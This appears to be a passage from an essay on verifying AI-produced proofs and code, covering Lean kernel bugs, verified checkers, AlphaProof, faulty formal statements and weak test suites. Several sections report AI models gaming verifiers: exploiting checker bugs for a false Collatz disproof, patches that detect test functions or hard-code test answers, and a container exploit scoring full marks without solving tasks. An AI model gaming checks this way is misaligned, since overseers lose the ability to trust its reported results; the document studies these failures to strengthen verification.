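A more serious case followed three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. According to de Moura, the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel's treatment of certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction on 28 July, and the developers had a fix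 ready an hour after the report. The bug also affected Comparator.

The false proof also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, but the version in use was a week old and had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. The proof exploited both bugs with one expression, which the kernel never inspected and the old version of nanoda inspected but wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

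Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the rival system Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had passed. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. He would prefer a simpler kernel. Systems such as HOL Light build complicated data types from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, so a mistake in that construction cannot make the system accept a contradiction.

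Paulson is right that a smaller kernel leaves less to go wrong, but two days after his post, de Moura reported evidence that a second checker does help. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in security to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. The mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from proofs offered in earnest, so they don't quite refute Paulson, but they do suggest that the two programs seldom fail in the same place. Storing proofs also lets anyone recheck an old one after a checker is repaired.

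Checkers vary in how independent they are of the official kernel. The checker lean4lean follows the kernel's design closely and had the same bug. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for such checkers, the two probably share other faults. *Lean4Lean* describes Mario Carneiro's ongoing work towards a mathematical proof that his checker is correct, work that had already exposed one soundness bug.

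Lean's developers now distribute two proof checkers that have themselves been verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the first, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of the developer Joachim Breitner. Claude proved that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker's own code, but not faults in the compiler or in the routines for handling large numbers. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now have to get past checkers built with two unrelated compilers. The verification is somewhat circular because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's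 proof, but a kernel bug would matter only if that particular proof had triggered it.

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to. That is one developer's experience, so a gate should not depend on agents leaving the bugs alone.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an agent that searches through possible Lean proofs. At each point in a proof, Lean displays the current assumptions and the remaining goals. From these, a neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes several tactics and estimates how many steps are left. Lean runs each tactic. The search discards those that fail and can continue from the new positions that the others produce. It concentrates on positions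 that seem close to a proof, but still tries some that it has explored little. If a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof, the search favours the part that looks hardest.

These verdicts guide the search, but every complete proof must also pass a separate final check. To work on one part of a proof at a time, AlphaProof fills the other parts with a placeholder axiom that proves anything, so a step that Lean accepts during the search may belong to a proof that never gets finished. In the final check, the standard Lean program processes the full statement and proof, and another command confirms that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

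AlphaProof's network first learned from proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and then from its own successes on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language. This training took the equivalent of about 80,000 days on one TPU, Google's AI chip. For the hardest problems, a language model also writes hundreds of thousands of variants, and the network trains on them before and while it attempts the original. The table shows the share of problems solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (excluding geometry) and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

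| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row took 360,000 times as much computing as the first. In the wide searches studied by Stroebl and colleagues and by Rao and colleagues, accepted answers were wrong more often as the search went on. Here, a proof that took 500 TPU-days passed the same final check as one that took two minutes, so there is no reason to trust it less.

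At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some required an answer as well as a proof, so a language model proposed 500 answers to each. AlphaProof then had ten minutes to try to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to one problem, 98% for another and 7% for a third. After two to three days of training on each problem, it proved three of the five, including one that only five contestants had solved. Together with a geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Two mathematicians judged the proofs by the competition's rules and gave them full marks.

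### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A person can read AlphaProof's olympiad proofs, but nobody has read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released it only as Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Referees who missed just one mistake in every 10,000 pages would still miss about 25 in a text of that length.

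The Lean and Mathlib communities based their certification on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier. The first was whether the formal statement is correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Next, dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the one in Mathlib. Finally, the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by outside programmers all accepted the proof. All these checkers used an export with no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere with them.

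Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the kernel accepted them all. The proof used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on and found no errors. The results cover both the original hypothesis and its generalisation to the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions.

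On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran this version through all six kernels that come with Lean, which took five hours, and all six accepted it. He could not use the usual sandbox on his computers, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT did and got the same result. The rewrite makes an undiscovered kernel bug an even less likely explanation, because whatever triggered the bug in the long version would also have to be present in the short one.

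Acceptance by a proof checker does not explain why the theorem is true. For a few days, people could not follow the accepted proof, although it was correct. Rubinstein's own guide to it, a 265-page draft, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On the day Alpöge released the code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page, human-written draft proof of the same conjecture. People could follow its argument, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

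Checking very large proofs takes a lot of memory and computing power. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, Buzzard describes trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura warns that the present method of running outside checkers cannot handle the largest projects. One project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. A verification method must be practical to run as well as sound, because a proof that nobody has the computing power to check remains unverified.

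### Why a long search does no harm

For most verifiers, someone has to estimate f, the share of wrong candidates the verifier accepts, from a sample of wrong candidates, and a sample can't show that f is small enough for a search like AlphaProof's. One experimental checker in the Lean Kernel Arena rejected all 49 faulty files. If those files were a random sample of an agent's mistakes, they would show with 95% confidence only that f is below about 6%, so even one wrong submission could have more than a 5% chance of being accepted. Suppose an agent submitted one wrong proof for each of AlphaProof's 80 million training problems. To keep the risk of any false acceptance at 5%, f would have to be below about one in 1.6 billion. To demonstrate that, a tester would need the checker to reject every one of nearly 5 billion faulty proofs.

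The argument that f is tiny rests instead on the kernel's design. The rules of Lean's logic derive only true statements from true statements, and the kernel accepts a term only if every step follows one of those rules. So if a statement does not follow from the axioms, no term can pass as its proof, however many the agent tries and whatever it learns from the rejections. In Mayo's terms, the test would certainly have given a less favourable result if the claim had been false. Con-leche's proof turns most of this argument into a theorem.

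The argument could still fail if the trusted base has a flaw. This risk differs from an ordinary error rate because the flaw either exists or doesn't. If q is the probability that the trusted base contains a flaw the search could hit, the risk of a false acceptance never exceeds q, however wide the search. The table compares an ordinary verifier with f = 0.0001 and a proof checker with q = 0.001, for an agent that has only wrong candidates. If the flaw exists, each try has a 0.0001 chance of hitting it. All these values are invented.

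| Tries N | Risk with the ordinary verifier | Risk with the proof checker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.1% |

The risk grows in both columns, but with the proof checker it stops rising at 0.1%. An agent that reads every error message, or studies the kernel's code, may reach that limit sooner but cannot exceed it. A proof from an enormous search is therefore almost as well supported as one from a short search. Similarly, a DNA match from a huge database is good evidence if the test hardly ever matches the wrong person.

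Running an accepted proof through other checkers makes it less likely that a false proof gets through, because it would have to hit a flaw in each of them. This works best if the search never had access to their verdicts. But their source code and bug reports are public, so they are not as well hidden as a secret set of tests. The false disproof of Collatz shows why it is important to use current versions.

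The base-rate objection also becomes much weaker. If f is zero, precision is 100% whatever the base rate, so nobody has to guess how often an agent is right about famous conjectures. The base rate matters only to the extent that q is above zero. A bug was a more plausible explanation for the Collatz disproof than a real solution, and finding the bug took three days. By the time the Riemann proof appeared, developers had repaired the known bugs and two verified checkers were available, so a bug was a very unlikely explanation.

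### Whether severity applies to a proof

A critic could object that none of this has much to do with severe testing. Mayo's theory concerns evidence that falls short of proof. A valid proof guarantees its conclusion if the axioms are true, so it makes no sense to give the proof a severity of 0.95 or 0.99. Mayo's second condition also depends on what would have happened if the claim had been false. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it could not have been false, so there is no such case to consider. On this view, severity applies only to the software.

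The objection is correct about the theorem, but the checker tests whether a particular file contains a valid proof of a particular statement. Agents often produce files that don't, so it makes sense to ask how likely the checker would be to reject such a file. The proof itself shows that the statement follows from the axioms. Severity therefore measures only the checking, which is all that the proposal to match freedom to verification requires.

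A strict follower of Mayo would not put a number on q, because a kernel either has a flaw or does not. They would apply severity to the kernel itself and ask how hard people had looked for a flaw. By that standard, the kernel's clean record before 2026 was weaker evidence than it seemed, since nobody had searched with tools as capable as those that later found several bugs in a few weeks. The repaired kernel that came out of that search has passed a much harder test, even though it has more known past bugs.

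Con-leche's proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians trust set theory partly because its axioms seem true and partly because a century of work has not produced a contradiction. The second reason is the kind of evidence Mayo's theory describes, because a contradiction, if one existed, would probably have been found by now.

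## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. If the statement differs from what its author meant, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Better kernels and extra checkers cannot find this mistake, because it lies outside the trusted base. Every verifier has this limit, because it takes its specification as given.

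### Two mistaken statements

A theorem draws a conclusion from hypotheses. If the hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows. Lean accepts this theorem:

```
theorem strange (n : Nat) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : 5 < n) : n = 100 := by
  omega
```

No number is both below 3 and above 5, so the theorem never applies. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. The tactic omega, which handles whole-number arithmetic, proves it by finding the contradiction. Under these assumptions, the same contradiction would prove any other conclusion, including the Riemann hypothesis.

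Real contradictions can be much harder to see. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project in which agents translate a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry concerns the zeros of a Fresnel integral in one quarter of the complex plane, numbered by absolute value. The Lean version numbered them by real part instead. That order has no first zero, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no sequence could satisfy the hypotheses. Lean accepted the proof, and every model judge in the study accepted the translation.

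In software, the usual danger is a missing requirement. The full sorting specification requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the numbers in the input. If its author forgets the second requirement, a program that returns an empty list for every input meets the specification, and the proof takes one line. Requiring the output to be as long as the input still allows a program that returns a list of zeros. Also requiring the same distinct values still allows a program that turns 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2.

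*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, distinguishes two properties of a specification. It is sound if every program that meets it is correct, and complete if every correct program meets it. A sorting specification that requires only ascending order is complete but unsound. One that requires each number to be larger than the last is incomplete, because it rejects correct output for a list with repeated numbers. An incomplete specification wastes an agent's effort, but an unsound one lets wrong programs pass with valid proofs.

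### How often statements are wrong

Several groups have measured error rates in formal mathematical statements. *ReForm* (2025) reports an expert review of miniF2F and ProofNet, two widely used collections of human-written Lean statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 statements, mostly from current research, and an audit of 100 of them. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks.

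*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the 161 human-written code specifications in the *CLEVER* benchmark (2025). *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) inspected specifications for which models had already produced verified programs.

| Source | Statements | Who judged them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReForm* | miniF2F | Experts | 16.4% |
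| *ReForm* | ProofNet | Experts | 38.5% |
| *Formal Conjectures* | 100 from the collection | People with help from models | At least 14% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 198 machine translations that compiled | Majority of three blinded reviewers | At least 27% |
| Sosso and colleagues | 161 human-written specifications | AI agents; the benchmark's authors agreed | 50% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Five per language and data source | The paper's authors | About 24% |
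| Ye and colleagues | 189 specifications by OpenAI's o3 | Automatic proofs and tests | About 48% |

These rates depend heavily on who judges and how strictly. A different audit of ProofNet counted 204 of 367 statements (56%) as incorrect. Mei and Douglas use the labels from that audit.

Specifications written by humans can be faulty. Of the 80 faulty specifications in the CLEVER audit, 48 contained mistakes in using Lean, such as "P and Q" where the author meant "if P then Q". Such faults often do not prevent a proof. Claude Opus 4.6 produced programs with accepted proofs for 104 of the tasks, and in 34 of these the specification was faulty. Those 34 proofs do not show that the programs are correct, although some of the programs may be.

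Newer models translate far more accurately. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the textbook statements, about 95% of the translations compiled. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of these, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4, or about 1% of the translations that compiled. The true rate may be higher, since nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both translating models may have seen the textbooks in training. The judge's many false alarms are another example of the base-rate effect. When very few translations are bad, even a fairly accurate judge will be wrong about most of the ones it rejects.

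Letting an agent revise its translation until Lean accepts it can produce more unfaithful translations, because a translation can compile without preserving the original meaning. When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages, the number of its translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. Two model judges considered 127 of these faithful, up from 45, and rejected 76, up from 9. The judges accepted 83% of translations when the agent took one or two steps and 12% when it took 19 to 24, though the longer runs presumably also involved harder statements.

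An average error rate can also hide where the errors occur. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). One main cause was that the system corrected students' slips to make the Lean version compile. The overall rate of 3.5% therefore understates the problem for anyone who wants to catch wrong steps.

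### Checking a statement

Five kinds of check can expose a wrong statement. The table applies them to the vacuous theorem, to the sorting specification that demands only ascending order, and to one of the GPT-5.2 agent's translations. The last of these translates the textbook's statement that a group of matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. In ordinary mathematics a singular matrix has no inverse, but Lean's library sets its inverse to zero. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the translation's hypotheses without containing the identity, so the translated statement is false.

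| Check | Vacuous theorem | Sorting specification | Matrix statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | If the reader sees the conflict | Usually | If the reader knows Lean's convention |
| Proving expected consequences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trying to prove the negation | Only for the hypotheses | No | Yes |
| Testing on known cases | Yes | If some cases have wrong outputs | If a case includes a singular matrix |
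| Comparing independent translations | Unless both share the mistake | Unless both share the mistake | Unless both share the mistake |

**Expert reading** can in principle catch any error, but experts disagree. The three reviewers scored the matrix translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. On 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, any two reviewers agreed only 70–75% of the time.

Models can do some of the reading. Mei and Douglas tested GPT-5.5 on 182 correct and 289 incorrect statements, many of the incorrect ones altered on purpose. It accepted 82% of the correct statements and 9.7% of the incorrect ones. They then added numerical tests, a test for vacuous proofs, and a second reading in which one model translates the Lean back into English and another compares the result with the source. This combination accepted only 1.7% of the incorrect statements, but it accepted just 55% of the correct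 ones.

**Trying to prove expected consequences** of a formal statement reveals statements that are too weak. For example, a correct sorting program returns a list as long as its input, but this can't be proved from a specification that only requires ascending order. The vacuous theorem also fails this check, because it implies nothing about any actual number. The check doesn't catch false statements, because anything can be proved from a falsehood. *Formal Conjectures* includes 2,144 small test statements, 98% of them with proofs, to show that its definitions behave as expected.

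**Trying to prove the negation** reveals statements that are too strong. The prover in *Ax-Prover* (2025) received a machine-translated claim that four primes add up to 190, although the hypotheses forced a sum of 17. It exposed the error by proving the negation. DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on its collection to look for both proofs and disproofs, and the results mostly expose mistranslations. A vacuous theorem has no disproof because it is true, so exposing it requires deriving a contradiction from its hypotheses. Mei and Douglas look for such contradictions by replacing the conclusion of a proved theorem with an arbitrary one. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion. They caught the error about the Fresnel integral this way.

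Machines can run such searches on a large scale. For *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 statements with many duplicates. They found 398 defects that Lean could certify, including 79 statements with concrete counterexamples. Half of the 398 defects were unsound axioms in a single benchmark.

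**Testing on known cases** can reveal errors in the source. One informal claim about power series was translated faithfully, and every model judge accepted the translation, but a numerical test showed that the claim itself fails for the exponential function. Tests of a specification must include wrong outputs. The weak sorting specification correctly accepts 1, 2, 3 as the output for 3, 1, 2, and only a test with a wrong output, such as the empty list, shows that it is too weak. Ye and colleagues therefore supply a median of 12 wrong cases and 5 right ones per task. Tests can still miss a statement that covers slightly too few cases or fails only at isolated points.

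CLEVER **compares independent translations** by requiring a model to prove that its own specification is equivalent to a hidden one. The model may fail only because the two specifications follow different but defensible readings of the task, as happened for 13 of the 161 entries. A successful proof can also be uninformative, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Claude proved two such equivalences.

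When a question should have a single answer, proofs of two different answers are strong evidence of a mistranslation. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports 225 statements for which Lean accepted proofs of two different answers. Two judges agreed that 187 of the statements were unfaithful and that 17 were faithful. When told about the two proofs, both judges changed their verdict on all 17.

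### What a wrong statement does to a wide search

Let m be the probability that a statement is wrong, and e the share of wrong statements that an agent can exploit by proving them without proving what the author meant. In the audit of *Formal Conjectures*, 14 of 100 statements were wrong. Seven of these were at least as hard as the intended problem, and four were impossible to prove. The other three were weaker than intended, so m × e is about 0.03.

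Suppose the proof checker is perfect, and each try has a probability u of finding the unintended proof if there is one. The risk that the search ends in an unintended proof is then

m × e × (1 − (1 − u)^N)

This rises towards a limit of m × e as N grows. The formula resembles the one for a flaw in the trusted base, with m × e in place of q, but 0.03 is far larger than any plausible q for a well-checked kernel. Running more kernels does not lower the risk. A narrower search lowers it only by missing the unintended proof, and will usually miss the harder, intended proofs as well. Any search wide enough to be useful on hard problems therefore carries nearly the full risk of m × e.

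The next table uses 1,000 statements, 30 of which are exploitable. Each try at an exploitable statement has a 10% chance of finding the unintended proof, and each try at any other statement has a 0.1% chance of finding the intended one. All of these values except the 30 are invented.

| Tries per statement | Unintended proofs | Intended proofs | Share unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 76% |
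| 10 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 30 | 92 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 613 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 970 | 3% |

An agent finds the easy, unintended proofs first, so under a proof checker, a surprisingly quick proof of a hard problem is a better reason for suspicion than a proof found after many attempts. With the weak verifiers that Rao and colleagues studied, by contrast, the doubtful acceptances were those that came after many attempts. If the agent can't solve any of the intended problems, every proof it finds is unintended, however long it searches. This is a serious concern for open conjectures, and the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect the statement by hand whenever someone proves one.

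Problem 124 in the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows how hard it can be to tell where a formal statement departs from what was meant. Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, proved a Lean version of the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof never used it. Both accounts can be right if the published wording was already weaker than Erdős intended, in which case even a perfect translation of it into Lean would have been too weak.

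The formula assumes that the statement stays fixed. If an agent may write a new translation whenever a proof attempt fails, each translation is another chance to produce an exploitable one. If each translation independently has a 3% chance of being exploitable, there is a 46% chance that at least one of 20 will be. Someone should therefore freeze the statement before the search for a proof begins, so that the agent can explore proofs freely but can't switch to an easier statement.

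### Famous theorems and mass-produced statements

A short, famous theorem is the easiest kind of statement to trust. Experts had vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. *Formal Conjectures* gives further examples, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (a long-standing problem in algebra) and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Both formal proofs used statements that were already in the collection, with only technical changes to the second, so nobody could have shaped them to suit the proofs. Many people had also had the chance and motive to find faults in them. In Mayo's terms, the claim that each statement is correct has passed a fairly severe test.

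Even a short statement depends on its definitions. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems, lists suspicious patterns in machine translations. One is defining the central concept as "True", which makes every theorem asserting it trivially true. A reader who looked only at the theorem would see nothing wrong. Established definitions in Mathlib are safer because many other theorems depend on them, and a wrong definition would probably have made some of those theorems unprovable.

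Machine-written libraries rarely get this scrutiny. The reference work that Mei and Douglas's agents are translating has 8,833 numbered equations. By late 2026 the agents had stated 1,326 of them and proved 1,142, but only 641 had passed the checks on the statement. At least 501 had therefore been proved without confirmation that the formal statement matched the original equation. If 1% of statements are wrong, a library of 10,000 will contain about 100 errors. These errors will not lead to a contradiction in Lean, since each statement is still a valid theorem, but they can mislead anyone who relies on the description in the comments.

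Whether such errors matter depends on what the statements are for. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million machine-written problems, and a mistranslated problem can still be useful practice. A specification for a shop's software has to be right, but it is usually new and long, and few people will read it.

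## Tests, scores and proofs in program synthesis

Most software has no formal specification, so developers check it by running it on examples. An agent's programs usually get the same kind of check. For some tasks, a scoring program can measure the result exactly, which makes a wrong answer less likely to pass. A proof about the code is stricter still because it covers every input.

### Why passing tests leaves f unknown

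Suppose a test suite has 100 inputs, drawn at random from those that users will supply. A program that is wrong on half of all inputs will almost certainly fail, but one that is wrong on one input in a million will pass 99.99% of the time. The false acceptance rate, f, therefore depends on how many of an agent's wrong programs are wrong on many inputs and how many are wrong on only a few, and a pass does not show what that mix is.

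A short list of tests can miss many errors. In 2023, Liu and colleagues' EvalPlus project expanded the tests for HumanEval, the Python exercises that Stroebl and colleagues later used, 80-fold. This cut models' measured pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many tries each model had, with the largest drop at the most tries (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026). Tests for human programmers miss errors too. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports 589 faulty programs by people, across 74 of the 106 problems examined, that had passed the official tests of AtCoder, a programming competition site.

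Failing an extra test doesn't always mean that a program is wrong. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used MBPP, a set of exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 tests each. A small model wrote 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and a review confirmed only about 48% of them as wrong. Zhang also points out that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Rerunning the tests therefore doesn't help, although rerunning a model judge might if its mistakes vary by chance.

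### Planting errors on purpose

Mutation testing, which dates from 1978, estimates f by experiment. The tester makes many copies of a correct program, puts one deliberate error in each, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of errors the tests catch, and the share they miss is an estimate of f. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) first removes any test that the correct program fails, because otherwise a suite that rejected every program would get a perfect score.

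The table applies the method to the three sorting tests, which use the lists 3, 1, 2 and 2, 1 and an empty list.

| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Returns the list unchanged | Caught |
| Sorts in descending order | Caught |
| Leaves the first number where it is | Caught |
| Loses the largest number | Caught |
| Crashes on an empty list | Caught |
| Goes through the list only once | Missed |
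| Removes repeated numbers | Missed |
| Ignores minus signs when comparing | Missed |
| Compares numbers as text, so that 10 comes before 9 | Missed |
| Leaves everything after the thousandth number unsorted | Missed |

The mutation score is 50%, so the estimate of f is 0.5. A fourth test, with the list 2, 2, 1, would catch both the single pass and the removal of repeated numbers. A fifth, with the list 10, 9, −20, would catch the two faulty comparisons. The score would then be 90% and the estimate of f would be 0.1. Only a list of more than a thousand numbers can catch the last error.

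Ten errors give only a very rough estimate of f. Even if they were a random sample of an agent's mistakes, at 95% confidence, missing one of the ten would be compatible with an f as high as 39%, and catching all ten would show only that f is below 26%.

Larger studies plant thousands of errors. The tests in *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark its makers had already audited and repaired, caught 3,311 of 4,008 planted errors, so f is about 17%. The paper presents this as a better measure than coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because coverage is only weakly related to how many faults a suite finds. For example, the three sorting tests would run every line of a simple sorting program but still miss half of the planted errors.

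*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, raised its mutation score from 61% to 96% by adding tests. This cut its estimated f from 39% to 4%, which is low enough to allow one try at a 5% risk. The 4% is probably too low, because the planted errors were also used to find the gaps that the new tests fill.

Some planted errors are harmless. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) damaged correct solutions to tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work through a command line. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 damaged solutions, which suggests an f of 33%. But 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, in some cases because the damage had only removed a printed message. Excluding those 34, the tests accepted 10 wrong solutions out of 99, or about 10%.

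A bigger sample of planted errors doesn't help if they differ from the errors the agent makes. If most of an agent's wrong sorting programs failed only on long lists, most of them would pass the five tests, even though the tests have a mutation score of 90%.

### When an agent looks for the gaps

An agent that tries to pass the tests makes different mistakes from one that tries to solve the task. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source Python projects, each with tests that the correct fix passes. *Veritas* deleted one line from the correct fix in about 130 of these tasks, and the tests rejected every damaged fix. If an agent's mistakes were like these deletions, f would be below about 2.3%.

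Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, instead asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model saw the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix. It submitted 127 patches for 49 tasks, and 18 (14%) passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. One patch applied the repair everywhere except inside the two test functions, which it detected at run time. Another set the required security options only for the file names that appeared in the test. The two studies sampled different tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

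Of the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 22.4% accepted at least one such patch. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the share rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training models, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks accepted one. Rajan originally reported 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified and 25% for R2E-Gym, and other papers still cite those figures. Rajan lowered the SWE-bench Verified figure after finding that three of the 14 flagged tasks had accepted only the correct fix, which the attacker had written by mistake.

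A patch that differs from the reference fix may still be legitimate. Counting only differences on inputs described in the fault report gives rates of 8.2% with Sonnet 4 and 21.8% with Sonnet 5.5 for SWE-bench Verified.

Planted errors can also reveal gaps in tests that attackers overlook. On DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, one-shot attacks by Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. But when *Veritas* removed one block of changes at a time from the correct fix, the tests gave full marks to at least one incomplete version on 36 of 106 tasks.

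Models that are simply trying to do well seem to submit far fewer wrong patches. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the five highest-scoring models on DeepSWE whose patches were available. Model reviewers confirmed that 12 of them (0.9%) were wrong, which is a lower bound. This low rate describes precision in ordinary use, but it is a poor guide to what happens when an operator gives the same models thousands of tries and lets them see the tests.

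### Defects in official verifiers

The *Veritas* audit covered the official verifiers of six benchmarks. It counted a defect only after running a candidate that exposed it.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accepted a wrong candidate or rejected a right one |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 tasks accepted a nearly correct run; on 24 more, doing nothing passed the database check |
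| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks gave an incomplete fix full marks |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks received different verdicts on identical input; 47 rejected a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 of 66 | 6 tasks accepted a defective output |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 39 of 70 | 3 tasks accepted a defective output |

The last two rows cover only the tasks whose reference solution ran properly in the team's own setup. MCP-Atlas uses a model as its judge, while the others mainly use programs.

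Some of the defects are large. One verifier in Agents' Last Exam compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so an agent can assign every transaction to "unknown customer" and get full marks. An agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of the airline tasks in τ²-bench. Wang and Qi used a similar database check as the trusted reference for their airline judge, so their estimate of f may inherit some of its mistakes.

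Tests also have a trusted base. The same paper recounts an exploit that scored 100% on three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving a single task. The official tests ran inside a container that the agent or its patch could alter, and the benchmark accepted whatever result the container reported. For an agent that can use this exploit, f is 1 regardless of how good the tests are.

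### Stricter tests and lost solutions

Adding tests lowers f, but it can also lower t, the share of correct programs that pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed before, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the team first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because they required behaviour of the reference fix that a valid alternative might not share.

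Tests written by models also need checking. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the successful attacks, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the correct fix. Running each new test on the correct fix identifies these faulty tests so they can be removed, and running it on the attack shows whether it blocks the attack.

Manual repair is slow and incomplete. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks in an earlier benchmark, which took 404 engineer-hours. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and still got wrong patches past the tests on 23. One of these patches was a table of answers to the 16 queries that the tests used.

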